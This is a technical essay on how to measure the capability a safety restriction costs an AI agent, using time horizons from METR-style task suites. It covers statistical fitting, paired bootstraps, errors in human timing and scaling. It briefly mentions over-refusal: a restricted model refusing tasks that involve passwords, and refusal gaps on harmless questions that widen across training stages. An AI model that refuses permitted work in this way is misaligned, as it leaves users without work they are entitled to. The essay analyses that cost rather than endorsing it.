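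The size and direction of the error depended on the model and the threshold. Flattening a curve tilts it around the center of the tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This lengthened the 50 percent horizons of strong models, which lie above that center, and shortened those of weak models. The 80 percent horizon was generally too short for all models. When METR removed the penalty, the 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80 percent horizon rose from 63 to 70 minutes.

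A developer who compared a baseline horizon estimated before the correction with a restricted model's horizon estimated after it could therefore find a false loss of 17 percent at one threshold and a false gain of 11 percent at the other. The only way to avoid this error is to keep the raw results and refit both models with the same version of the software.

The correction also affects slopes inferred from older horizons. The slopes inferred from METR's 2025 figures are about 0.91 for o3 and 0.81 for GPT-5. Without the penalty, Zhao got 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5 on the same suite, although part of the difference may be due to which tasks Zhao included. Claude Opus 4.6's slope of about 0.6 comes from the corrected fit, so it differs from the earlier models' slopes by more than it would appear to from the older figures.

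### What to report

A developer should publish each model's success rate in several bands of human time, such as under a minute, 1 to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, 1 to 4 hours and over 4 hours, with the number of tasks and task families in each. This is the most useful result, and it doesn't require fitting a curve. For the pair in the two-point example, the rates would show that the restriction lowered success by five percentage points on one-minute tasks and didn't change it on eight-hour tasks.

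The developer should then fit curves to both models' results in the same few ways, including at least a shared slope, separate slopes and a separate lapse rate, and publish every horizon ratio. If the fits nearly agree, one figure can represent them all. In the example, the change in the 50 percent horizon ranges from a 30 percent loss to a 23 percent gain, so the results don't support a single figure at that threshold. All four fits show a loss in the 80 percent horizon, but the estimates range from 27 to 71 percent. The developer should decide before the test which fit will provide the headline figure, so that the results can't influence the choice.

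METR's edited-data test can help explain why fits disagree. The developer counts every task under 15 minutes as a success for both models and refits the curves. If the horizon ratio moves close to 1, the apparent cost came mainly from short tasks, and the developer should read those failed runs. In the two-point example, the edited results would be identical for both models, so the ratio would be exactly 1. This refit ignores real failures, so it can't replace the original comparison.

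The cause of a change in slope can't be determined from the average success curve alone, even if the change appears under every fit. Mixing riskier and safer tasks can make the risk of failure seem to fall as tasks get longer. Zhao proves that such a mixture, with a constant risk for each task, could produce any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less, but the same curve could also come from tasks on which the risk rises as the work goes on. The developer should publish the result of every run, because repeated runs of the same task show how often an agent that succeeds once succeeds again, which the average curve doesn't show.

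## How precisely a difference between two horizons can be known

If a restriction shortens a 12-hour horizon by 28 percent, the new horizon is 8.6 hours. Both figures are well inside the 95 percent confidence interval that Cotra quotes for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower bound for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 times for Mythos Preview, while the unrestricted horizon in the example is only 1.4 times the restricted one.

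Each of these intervals describes the uncertainty in METR's estimate of one model's horizon. A developer comparing two versions of a model needs an interval for the ratio of their horizons, which can be much narrower. A 28 percent loss may therefore be measurable, even though these intervals are too wide to show it.

### How METR calculates an interval

METR uses a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result depends on chance by recalculating it from many random resamples of the same data. To build one resample, METR draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task, in the same way. It recomputes the weights and fits a new curve to get a new horizon. METR repeats this thousands of times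 and takes the middle 95 percent of the horizons as the interval.

Drawing whole families matters because a model tends to succeed or fail at related tasks together. With about 80 families, each one is missing from roughly 37 percent of the resamples, so the interval reflects how much the horizon would change if METR had written different tasks.

The intervals for the strongest models are wide because few tasks are hard enough for them. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took 16 hours or longer when METR tested Mythos Preview. If each came from its own family, a resample could easily contain two of them or nine. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A resample that misses most of the other five has hardly any long tasks that the model always fails, so the fitted curve crosses 50 percent far beyond the end of the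 suite. The interval therefore extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it.

Adding long tasks makes horizon estimates more precise. METR (2026) reported significantly tighter intervals for recent models after Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours. Before that change, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January note on the limits of the method, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. 3.5 hours is 46 percent less than 6.5 hours, a larger difference than the loss in the example.

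A few tasks can change a measured horizon substantially, as a check in METR's March 2026 note shows. About 15 percent of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50 percent horizons by 5 to 10 percent, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is good at optimization problems generally. A safety restriction that damaged that one skill could therefore make the model's horizon appear much shorter.

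### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

If the suite contains several long tasks that are unusually easy for AI agents, the measured horizons of both the baseline model and the restricted model will be too long. If both are too long by the same factor, the error cancels when the developer divides one by the other. Kwa makes this point about METR's published models, whose results are correlated, but says the error bars for comparisons are only "a bit smaller". Those models come from different companies and generations. Two versions of one model should be more alike, so more of the error should cancel.

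How much cancels depends on how many tasks one model passes and the other fails. Suppose the baseline and restricted models each attempt the same 100 unrelated tasks once, and the baseline passes 50 and the restricted model 45. The restricted model may have failed five tasks that the baseline passed and gained none, which gives a correlation of about 0.9 between the two sets of results. Or it may have lost 15 and gained 10, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. The success rate drops by five percentage points either way, but in the second case 10 of the 25 changes are gains, so the drop could more easily be luck.

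If w is half the width of each model's interval on a scale of natural logarithms, and r is the correlation between the errors in the two horizons, then half the width of the interval for the ratio is

w√(2(1 − r))

The table applies the formula to a measured ratio of 0.72. Kwa says that METR's intervals have historically spanned about a factor of two in each direction. The last column uses the width of Opus 4.6's interval. The formula treats errors as symmetric on the logarithmic scale, which is only roughly true for Opus 4.6.

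| Test | Correlation | Interval for the ratio, each horizon known within a factor of 2 | Interval for the ratio, each horizon as uncertain as Opus 4.6's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model | 0 | 0.27 to 1.92 | 0.12 to 4.3 |
| Same tasks, 15 lost and 10 gained | 0.5 | 0.36 to 1.44 | 0.20 to 2.5 |
| Same tasks, 5 lost and none gained | 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.41 to 1.27 |
| Same tasks, nearly identical results | 0.99 | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.86 |

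An interval that includes 1 means the restriction may not have shortened the horizon. With separate tests, the developer can't tell a 28 percent loss from a large gain. With a correlation of 0.9, the loss is just detectable if each horizon is known within a factor of two, but a model as close to the edge of the suite as Opus 4.6 needs a correlation of about 0.97. Even the 0.9 row is a little optimistic for 100 tasks. If the restriction had no effect and the outcomes of five tasks changed by chance, all five would change in the same direction about one time in 16.

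The developer can't look up the correlation in METR's published intervals, because METR resamples separately for each model. A paired bootstrap measures it directly:

1. Draw task families with replacement, and tasks within them, once for both models.
2. For each chosen task, draw from the baseline model's runs and, separately, from the restricted model's runs.
3. Recompute the weights, fit both curves and divide the restricted model's horizon by the baseline model's.
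4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the ratios.

If a resample has too few hard tasks, both models are affected, and their horizons rise together. Nguyen and Fithian used the same principle to compare statistical models of METR's data. They calculated paired differences in accuracy, with the 79 task families as the units. Treating every run as an independent unit would make the interval far too narrow.

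Fitting both models' curves with the same slope should narrow the interval further, because a few failures on easy tasks could no longer change one curve's slope without changing the other's.

Pairing can't remove errors that affect only one model. Although every model attempted the same tasks, the four RE-Bench tasks raised Opus 4.6's horizon far more than those of other models, so they would distort its ratio to any of them. The paired bootstrap also treats both models as fixed, but two training runs with identical recipes can produce slightly different agents. Measuring that difference requires training each version more than once.

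### Why more runs are a poor substitute for more tasks

Running each task more often is the easiest way to collect more data, since nobody has to write a new task or time another person. But it adds little precision to the estimate of a single model's horizon, because repeated runs of a task usually agree, as they did in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian account for this agreement with a correlation parameter that reduces the influence of tasks with many runs.

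The standard error of an agent's average success rate shows the effect. For m unrelated tasks with n runs each, it is

√( (p(1 − p)/m) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) )

where p is the average success rate and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term in the last bracket. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which split evenly into sure successes, sure failures and mixed results, ρ is two thirds if the mixed third succeed half the time. Going from one run per task to six then reduces the standard error by 15 percent, and going from six to sixty reduces it by less than 4 percent more. Doubling the number of tasks reduces it by 29 percent.

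Extra runs can help more in a paired comparison, because differences between tasks partly cancel and chance variation between runs makes up more of the remaining error. Suppose 100 tasks divide into thirds like GPT-5's, and a restriction lowers success on the uncertain third from 50 percent to 35, a loss of five points overall. The standard error of the loss is about 1.8 points with six runs per task and 0.9 with sixty. If the restriction instead turns five sure successes into sure failures, the standard error falls only from 2.7 points to 2.2, because more runs of the same tasks can't show how many other tasks the restriction would ruin. The first six runs of each task should be enough to show which case is closer to the truth.

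### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap treats every human time as exact. In the March note, the statistician Alex Barry estimated how far off these times are by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80 percent of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of 4. The geometric mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6 for 80 percent of tasks, but most of the longest tasks have only an estimate. The far longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 should make the strongest models easier to tell apart, but their lengths are also estimates, according to Newsroom America.

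Errors in the estimated task lengths bias the measured horizons. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have been overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely to have had a lucky day. A task recorded as 30 hours may really take 20, so the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models come out too long. The errors also flatten the success curve, which makes 80 percent horizons too short.

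Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. For the other, called simulation and extrapolation, Barry added random errors of increasing size to the human times, fitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each error level, and recorded how the horizon changed. Barry then extended that trend backward, past the real data, to estimate the horizon with error-free human times. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

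| Fit | 50% horizon, before → after correction | 80% horizon, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h → 7.6 h | 70 min → 76 min |
| Logistic, own slope, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h → 7.1 h | 77 min → 85 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h → 6.8 h | 68 min → 74 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h → 7.9 h | 96 min → 90 min |

The corrected 50 percent horizons are much closer together than the original ones, which suggests that some of the disagreement between curves came from how errors in the times affect them. But the size of the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150 percent. For frontier models, Barry could not rule out any true reduction in the horizon from zero to 60 percent.

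In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human completion times when estimating the horizons, which widened their confidence intervals by 14 percent. This increase is small compared with the width that comes from the choice of tasks, which METR also considers the main source of uncertainty. Widening an interval doesn't correct a bias, so this result is compatible with Barry's finding that the strongest models' horizons are probably too long.

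A horizon ratio avoids some of these problems. Kwa notes that top engineers would finish METR's tasks faster than the people it hired, and that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the times by about 25 percent. If either change affected every task equally, the ratio would stay at 0.72. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Even if the horizon rose by 28 percent for either the baseline or the restricted model and by 47 percent for the other, the ratio would change by only about 15 percent. The increases for two versions of one model should differ much less than that.

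Errors that vary with task length don't cancel in the ratio of two horizons. With separate slopes, Barry's correction shortened Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 36 percent but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. If it shortened a baseline model's 12-hour horizon by 36 percent and a restricted model's 8.6-hour horizon by 30 percent, the ratio would rise from 0.72 to 0.78, and the developer would have overstated the loss. With a shared slope, the correction is only 6 percent for Opus 4.6, so it would probably change the ratio very little.

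The bias could also go the other way if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks, so a recorded doubling would represent more than a true doubling of human time. In that case, the measured ratio would understate the loss.

A developer can add random errors to the human times in each resample of the paired bootstrap, using the same altered times for both models. The spread of the ratios would show how sensitive the result is to mistimed tasks. This would not correct the existing timing errors, because the recorded times already contain one set and the bootstrap would add another.

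### Two meanings of an 80 percent horizon

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also disputed what METR's 80 percent horizon measures, arguing that the published figures were roughly ten times too long. Moss fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and distinguished two horizons. The "typical" 80 percent horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" 80 percent horizon is the length at which it completes 80 percent of randomly picked tasks of that length.

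The typical and marginal horizons agree at 50 percent, where easy and hard tasks balance, but differ at 80 percent. A task much easier than average can raise the agent's chance only from 80 percent to 100, while a much harder one can lower it to nearly zero. The agent therefore needs shorter tasks to average 80 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss assumed that METR's method produced something close to the typical horizon, and pointed out that customers need the marginal one.

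Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its logistic curve to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard alike, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length, which it would need for a typical horizon. Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one to report, but Barry's similar model gave 80 percent horizons for recent AI models that were about twice METR's, rather than a tenth. Barry suspected that Moss's model counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That would make tasks of equal length seem more varied than they are and lower the marginal horizon.

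Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but also doubted that it was marginal, because METR doesn't explicitly average over differences in difficulty. Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument. Nguyen and Fithian define a model's success curve as its average success on tasks of a given length, which is the marginal definition, and a logistic regression on all the runs estimates that average directly, as long as the curve is roughly logistic. Local regression, which doesn't assume a logistic shape, gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80 percent horizon of about 67 minutes before any correction for noise, close to the 70 minutes from logistic regression. If METR's figure were ten times too long, the two estimates should differ widely.

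For measuring a safety restriction, the dispute matters less than it seems. Suppose an agent's chance of completing a particular task is

p = σ(a(ln h − ln t − ε))

where ε is how much harder the task is than others of its length, and a is the slope for individual tasks, which is steeper than the slope β of the average curve. A typical task has an ε of zero, so the typical 80 percent horizon is h divided by a fixed number, e^(1.39/a). For the marginal horizon, the developer averages p over all values of ε. The average depends on h and t only through their ratio, so it reaches 80 percent when t is h divided by some other, larger number. A restriction that lowers the logit by the same amount on every task reduces h and leaves both divisors alone. Both horizons shrink by the same factor.

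Kwa compared the figures for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how a uniform loss with a horizon ratio of 0.72 would change each figure.

| 80% horizon | Before | After | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (Moss) | 110 min | 79 min | 31 min |
| METR's logistic | 42 min | 30 min | 12 min |
| Marginal (Moss) | 5 min | 3.6 min | 1.4 min |

The time lost varies by a factor of 22 across the rows, but the ratio is the same in each. This holds only if the variation in difficulty is the same for both models and at all lengths.

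It fails when a restriction affects only some tasks. If the restricted model always refuses the 5 percent of tasks that involve passwords, its chance of completing any other task of average difficulty is unchanged. The typical horizon is computed for such a task, so it shows no loss. The marginal horizon does fall, because it covers a random selection of tasks, including the refused ones. A developer who fits a model like Moss's should therefore calculate the horizon ratio from the marginal horizons, and check that the refused tasks come from enough families for the paired bootstrap to measure how common they are.

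## Whether equal changes in horizon are equal losses of capability

Counting losses in doublings treats a fall from 20 minutes to 10 as equal to a fall from 12 hours to 6. This is right only if each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale. METR assumes this by fitting a logistic curve, in which each doubling lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it failed for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

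### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve. The simpler of their two statistical models is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of one AI system, β is a slope that all the systems share, and f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's version, f(log₂ t) is just log₂ t. Here f can take almost any smooth shape, provided it never falls. All 26 systems share the same f, so it describes the tasks and not any particular system. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for each system, which did not improve predictions.

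In the second model, each task's difficulty is f(log₂ t) plus one random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself. The model estimates each task's difficulty from the results of all the systems that attempted it, and these estimates can be plotted against human time.

Task difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. That is why going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

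To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the fifth. They scored the predictions on 12 measures, using four kinds of error and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both flexible models beat the shared-slope logistic on all 12. Much of the gain came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. The improvement for most single systems is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the systems.

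Over the whole range, human time is still a good guide to difficulty. Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks from AI results alone, and a linear fit on the logarithm of human time explained 81 percent of the variation in those estimates. A line can fit that well from seconds to hours even if difficulty stays flat over about four doublings of human time within that range.

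The stretch may partly reflect how people spend their time. Witkin's January 2026 critique, *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's review of 50 recorded human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An agent reads instructions in moments, so those minutes lengthen the task without making it much harder for the agent.

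### How the flat stretch changes a horizon ratio

Suppose a restriction lowers the logit of success by δ on tasks of every length. The number of doublings lost is then roughly

doublings lost = δ/(β f′)

where f′ is the amount of difficulty that one doubling of human time adds near the agent's horizon. In the flat stretch f′ is small, so a slight loss of ability becomes a large loss of horizon.

In this illustration, difficulty rises by 1 unit per doubling outside the flat stretch and by 0.2 units inside it. With the example agent's slope of 0.42 per doubling and the same drop of 0.20 logits as before, the restriction reduces the difficulty each model can handle by 0.48 units. The table shows the effect on five models that differ only in ability.

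| Baseline horizon | Restricted horizon | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 43 s | 0.72 |
| 3 min | 93 s | 0.52 |
| 20 min | 3.8 min | 0.19 |
| 40 min | 24 min | 0.60 |
| 12 h | 8.6 h | 0.72 |

A developer who tested the restriction on the 20-minute model and assumed the same ratio would apply to the 12-hour model would expect the latter's horizon to fall to 2.3 hours. The developer might then drop the restriction, even though it would have left a horizon of 8.6 hours. This could easily happen, because developers run early experiments on small or briefly trained models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, both had horizons inside the flat stretch.

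The size of the exaggeration depends on how the developer estimates the horizon. A flexible curve or a local average follows the bend and shows the exaggeration in full. A straight-line fit with a shared slope draws on tasks of every length and mostly smooths the bend away. With tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, it would show a loss of roughly a third for both the 20-minute model and the 12-hour one. However, the straight-line fit may get the horizons themselves wrong. For some of the six systems in or near the flat stretch, the flexible models gave horizons outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

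The suite ends at 30 hours, and nobody knows whether there are other flat or steep stretches beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to continue the straight line. A model with a 50% time horizon of one working week is already past the range they could check, so a ratio of 0.72 there might represent a larger or smaller loss of ability than at 12 hours.

### Carrying a cost from a small model to a large one

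Even on a perfectly regular scale, the restriction might not lower the logit by the same amount in models of different sizes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models of several sizes on people's judgments of which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The smaller models got much worse at a wide range of language tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at tests without worked examples and did as well as before on tests with them. Bai and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating from small models, which in this case would have wrongly predicted a loss in the larger ones.

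The error can also go the other way. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, studies the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety target. The paper treats the total effort as a sum of terms, one for each risk, that each grow as some power of model size. The fastest-growing term may be negligible in small models and dominate in large ones. Canale proves that a curve fitted to small models will underestimate how fast the total grows in large ones. In a test on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computing power needed to correct risky stated dispositions rose by about 40 percent with each doubling of model size, and the rise was steeper among the larger models. Canale measures the effort of making a model safe rather than the capability lost, but the proof would also apply to a capability loss made up of several harms that grow at different rates.

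Canale also defines the capability cost as the loss when a model reaches a stated level of safety, so models of different sizes need to be compared at the same level. If the same training makes the large model stop before 95 percent of risky actions and the small one before only 60 percent, the two losses are measured at different levels of safety.

A model's size may matter less than how it is trained. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often models refuse culturally sensitive questions than harmless ones. Across 17 models, this gap had a correlation of 0.17 with model size, which could easily be due to chance, but within two model families the gap grew with each later stage of training. Extra refusals are only one part of a capability loss, but the result suggests that a trial on a small model should at least include every training stage planned for the large one, in the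 same order.

It makes sense to run the trial at three or more model sizes, with the same recipe and safety target, and record the drop in the logit at each. The developer can then extrapolate that drop and only then convert it into a horizon, using the large baseline model's slope.

### Whether any scale of capability has equal steps

Correcting for the flat stretch makes equal steps correspond to equal changes in difficulty for AI systems. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI can settle whether these are also equal changes in capability. That would require measuring capability on an interval scale, where one unit always stands for the same amount, as one degree Celsius always stands for the same increase in temperature.

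Lewis separates two links in any measurement, one from the score to the trait that the test measures and one from that trait to what people care about. Loose links are enough for ranking, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test is probably better at math than someone who gets 4. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first person is 50 percent better, because that would require both links to be almost exact.

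Statistical models of test results don't remove the problem. Under a logistic curve, a rise from 27 to 50 percent success counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 27 to 88 percent as three. Those distances depend on the choice of curve, and Lewis points out that a clipped straight line fits the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index about as well. In a Rasch model, where every task has the same slope, units of ability are equal in one respect, because each multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Lewis still considers this the wrong quantity, because the odds of passing a set of coding tasks could be any increasing function of coding skill.

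The argument is strongest against measuring capability in hours. On the newer suite, Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon was about two and a half times as long as Claude Opus 4.5's. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. A logarithmic scale avoids this conclusion, and Lewis thinks it is closer to most people's impressions. It also fits research on human test-takers, whose completion times grow exponentially as a problem gets harder for them. But Lewis considers the choice of a logarithm an interpretation that the data can't confirm.

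One reply is that different methods agree. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores α from their second model to match METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale, the two sets were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons were closer to these scores than to the horizons from the second model itself, so METR's straight-line method had in effect been measuring ability and expressing it in minutes. This is good evidence that a developer can treat the published log horizons as ability scores. The agreement doesn't answer Lewis, because both sets come from the same passes and failures through the same logistic function. Lewis notes that even the raw share of tasks completed tracks the log horizon closely, at about six percentage points per doubling.

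The loss from a restriction is a small change near one point on the scale. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, so scales that give very different pictures of the history of AI can still give similar comparisons of two restrictions on one model. Suppose one restriction lowers the 12-hour agent's horizon by 0.48 doublings and another lowers it by 0.24. The first loss is twice as large in doublings and 1.9 times as large in hours (3.4 against 1.8). But if a 12-hour agent and a 4-minute agent lose the same number of doublings, their losses in hours differ by a factor of 180, and nothing in the data shows which comparison is right.

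So Lewis's objection does little to weaken a comparison between two restrictions on the same model, as long as the model's horizon isn't near a bend such as the one at 30 minutes. It does far more to weaken a claim that safety training reduces capability less in one generation of models than in the one before. But Lewis allows that people can often rank gaps as well as levels when the gaps differ greatly, so a developer could still say that a restriction that shortened one model's horizon by three doublings was worse than one that shortened another's by a tenth of a doubling.

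### Reporting the loss as ability

The developer could skip the conversion to human time and report the change in α. In the table above, the horizon ratio ranges from 0.19 to 0.72, while the loss of ability is 0.20 in every row. An ability score also doesn't require accurate human times for the longest tasks, since the results of many AI systems can establish how hard a task is.

A loss of 0.20 logits means little to most readers, but comparing it with the difference between known models helps. If the baseline model is 1.0 logits more capable than the version it replaces, the restriction removes a fifth of that improvement. This comparison is fairly safe when the two models are close in capability.

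An ability score makes refusals on a few easy tasks look like a slight loss of skill at everything, as does a horizon fitted with a shared slope. In Nguyen and Fithian's second model, α also refers to the logit on a task of known difficulty. The same damage gives a larger number on that scale than on the average success curve, so the developer has to say which model it used.

Ability is the better unit for a small model in the flat stretch. For a model with a horizon of several hours, the developer can publish both the horizon ratio for readers and the change in α for comparison with trials on other models.

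### Work other than software

A developer may also want to know how much capability customers who don't write software lose under the restriction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from records of Tesla's self-driving software. In early 2025, the best models' horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, math contests and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. In the January 2026 note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

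A shorter horizon wouldn't matter if the ratio stayed the same, but there is little reason to expect that. The restriction that adds a 1 percent risk of failure for each human hour shortens the 12-hour agent's horizon by 27 percent. Suppose the same agent's horizon is 50 times shorter, about 14 minutes, when it operates office software, and its success curve has the same slope. The extra risk has so little time to build up in jobs of that length that the horizon shrinks by less than 1 percent. But if office work contains 50 times as many risky steps per hour, because the agent keeps sending messages and changing records, the loss is 27 percent again. The developer can't tell from tests on software engineering tasks which case is closer to the truth.

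Some kinds of work have no useful horizon to shorten. In METR's data on video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that the rate would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to a job's price. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if each doubling of the time a task takes humans divided the odds of success by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

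Much ordinary office work appears to fall below that cutoff. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from a US government list of occupations. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, so each doubling divided the odds by only about 1.08. In METR's data, a tenfold increase lowered the log-odds by 1.08.

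With a curve that flat, a fall in success from 50 to 45 percent shortens the horizon by 82 percent. At the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, the same fall shortens it by 35 percent. The 82 percent figure is a very poor measure of the lost work, since the restricted model still does 45 jobs in 100, down from 50. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report changes in success rates for this reason, and a developer should do the same for such tasks.

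The contrast between software and other work doesn't fully explain the difference, since computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29 in this survey, close to the overall figure. Half of the 22 job families, including legal work, had no reliable slope. METR's very short tasks don't explain the difference either, because leaving them out lowers METR's slope only to 0.99. Errors in the reported times could explain it only if they were implausibly large, with a median factor of 5.5. Mertens and colleagues think a likelier reason is that most of METR's tasks have a definite right answer that a program can check, while theirs are open-ended. Their models also had to give one written answer of no more than 700 words, with all the necessary information in the prompt. The survey therefore shows how the unit behaves outside METR's suite, but it couldn't measure how much a rule about risky actions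 reduces capability, because such a rule would hardly ever apply in this kind of test.

Witkin doubts that METR's tasks represent even real software work. METR scored its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real jobs, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, and hardly anything in them changes unless the agent changes it. Witkin's conclusion that the results mean almost nothing goes too far, because human time predicts success on these tasks well. As one reader replied, the useful question is how well the results generalize to other work.

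The criticism is serious, though, when the tasks are used to measure how much capability a safety restriction removes. If few mistakes in the test suite do lasting damage, a stop-and-ask rule will rarely interrupt the agent. The measured loss could then be close to zero even for an agent that stops several times a day at a customer's office. Before reporting a loss from METR-style tasks, the developer can count how often the rule was triggered per human hour in the test and compare that rate with logs from actual use. If the rates differ by a factor of ten, the developer needs to test the two models on the customer's kind of work.

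## What comparisons of real safety training show

No published study appears to report the effect of a safety restriction as a change in time horizon. METR publishes horizons for individual released models, and researchers who test models before and after safety training report their results as percentages. Those results still show how large the capability loss can be, and at least one can be converted into a rough horizon ratio. Their reliability depends mostly on which models the researchers compared and what they counted as success.

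### Choosing the two models

The baseline and restricted models should start from the same trained model and run in the same scaffold with the same limits on time and tokens. They should also get the same amount of further training, because extra training of any kind can change a model. The untouched starting model is therefore a poor baseline. A better one is the starting model trained on an equal amount of neutral data, meaning examples of similar length and format that have nothing to do with safety.

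*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a safety-trained model should be compared with one that had the same ordinary training but no safety data. Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Of their demonstrations, 2,199 showed ordinary tasks, 460 showed an agent avoiding a hazard such as a fake login page and then finishing the job, and 81 showed an agent refusing. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the original model completed 41.8 percent of tasks and the model trained on the full mix completed 49.7 percent. A third model, trained on the ordinary demonstrations alone for the same number of steps, completed 49.0 percent. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from ordinary practice, and adding the safety data changed the score by less than one point. A before-and-after comparison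 without the third model would have credited the whole eight-point gain to safety training.

Many definitions of the safety tax leave out this control. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the tax against the model before safety training. It also treats any gain as a tax of zero, which biases averages upward. Suppose a restriction has no effect, and chance typically moves the measured difference by 2.5 points in either direction. Setting the gains to zero would then produce an average tax of about one point. Recording gains as negative losses avoids this bias.

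A shared token limit can also be unfair if it is tight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits each run in its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, recent models benefit disproportionately from a higher limit. If a restriction makes an agent write out more checks, a tight limit will make it fail some tasks it could have finished with more tokens. A developer can run both models under a tight limit and a generous one to see how much of the loss comes from running out of tokens.

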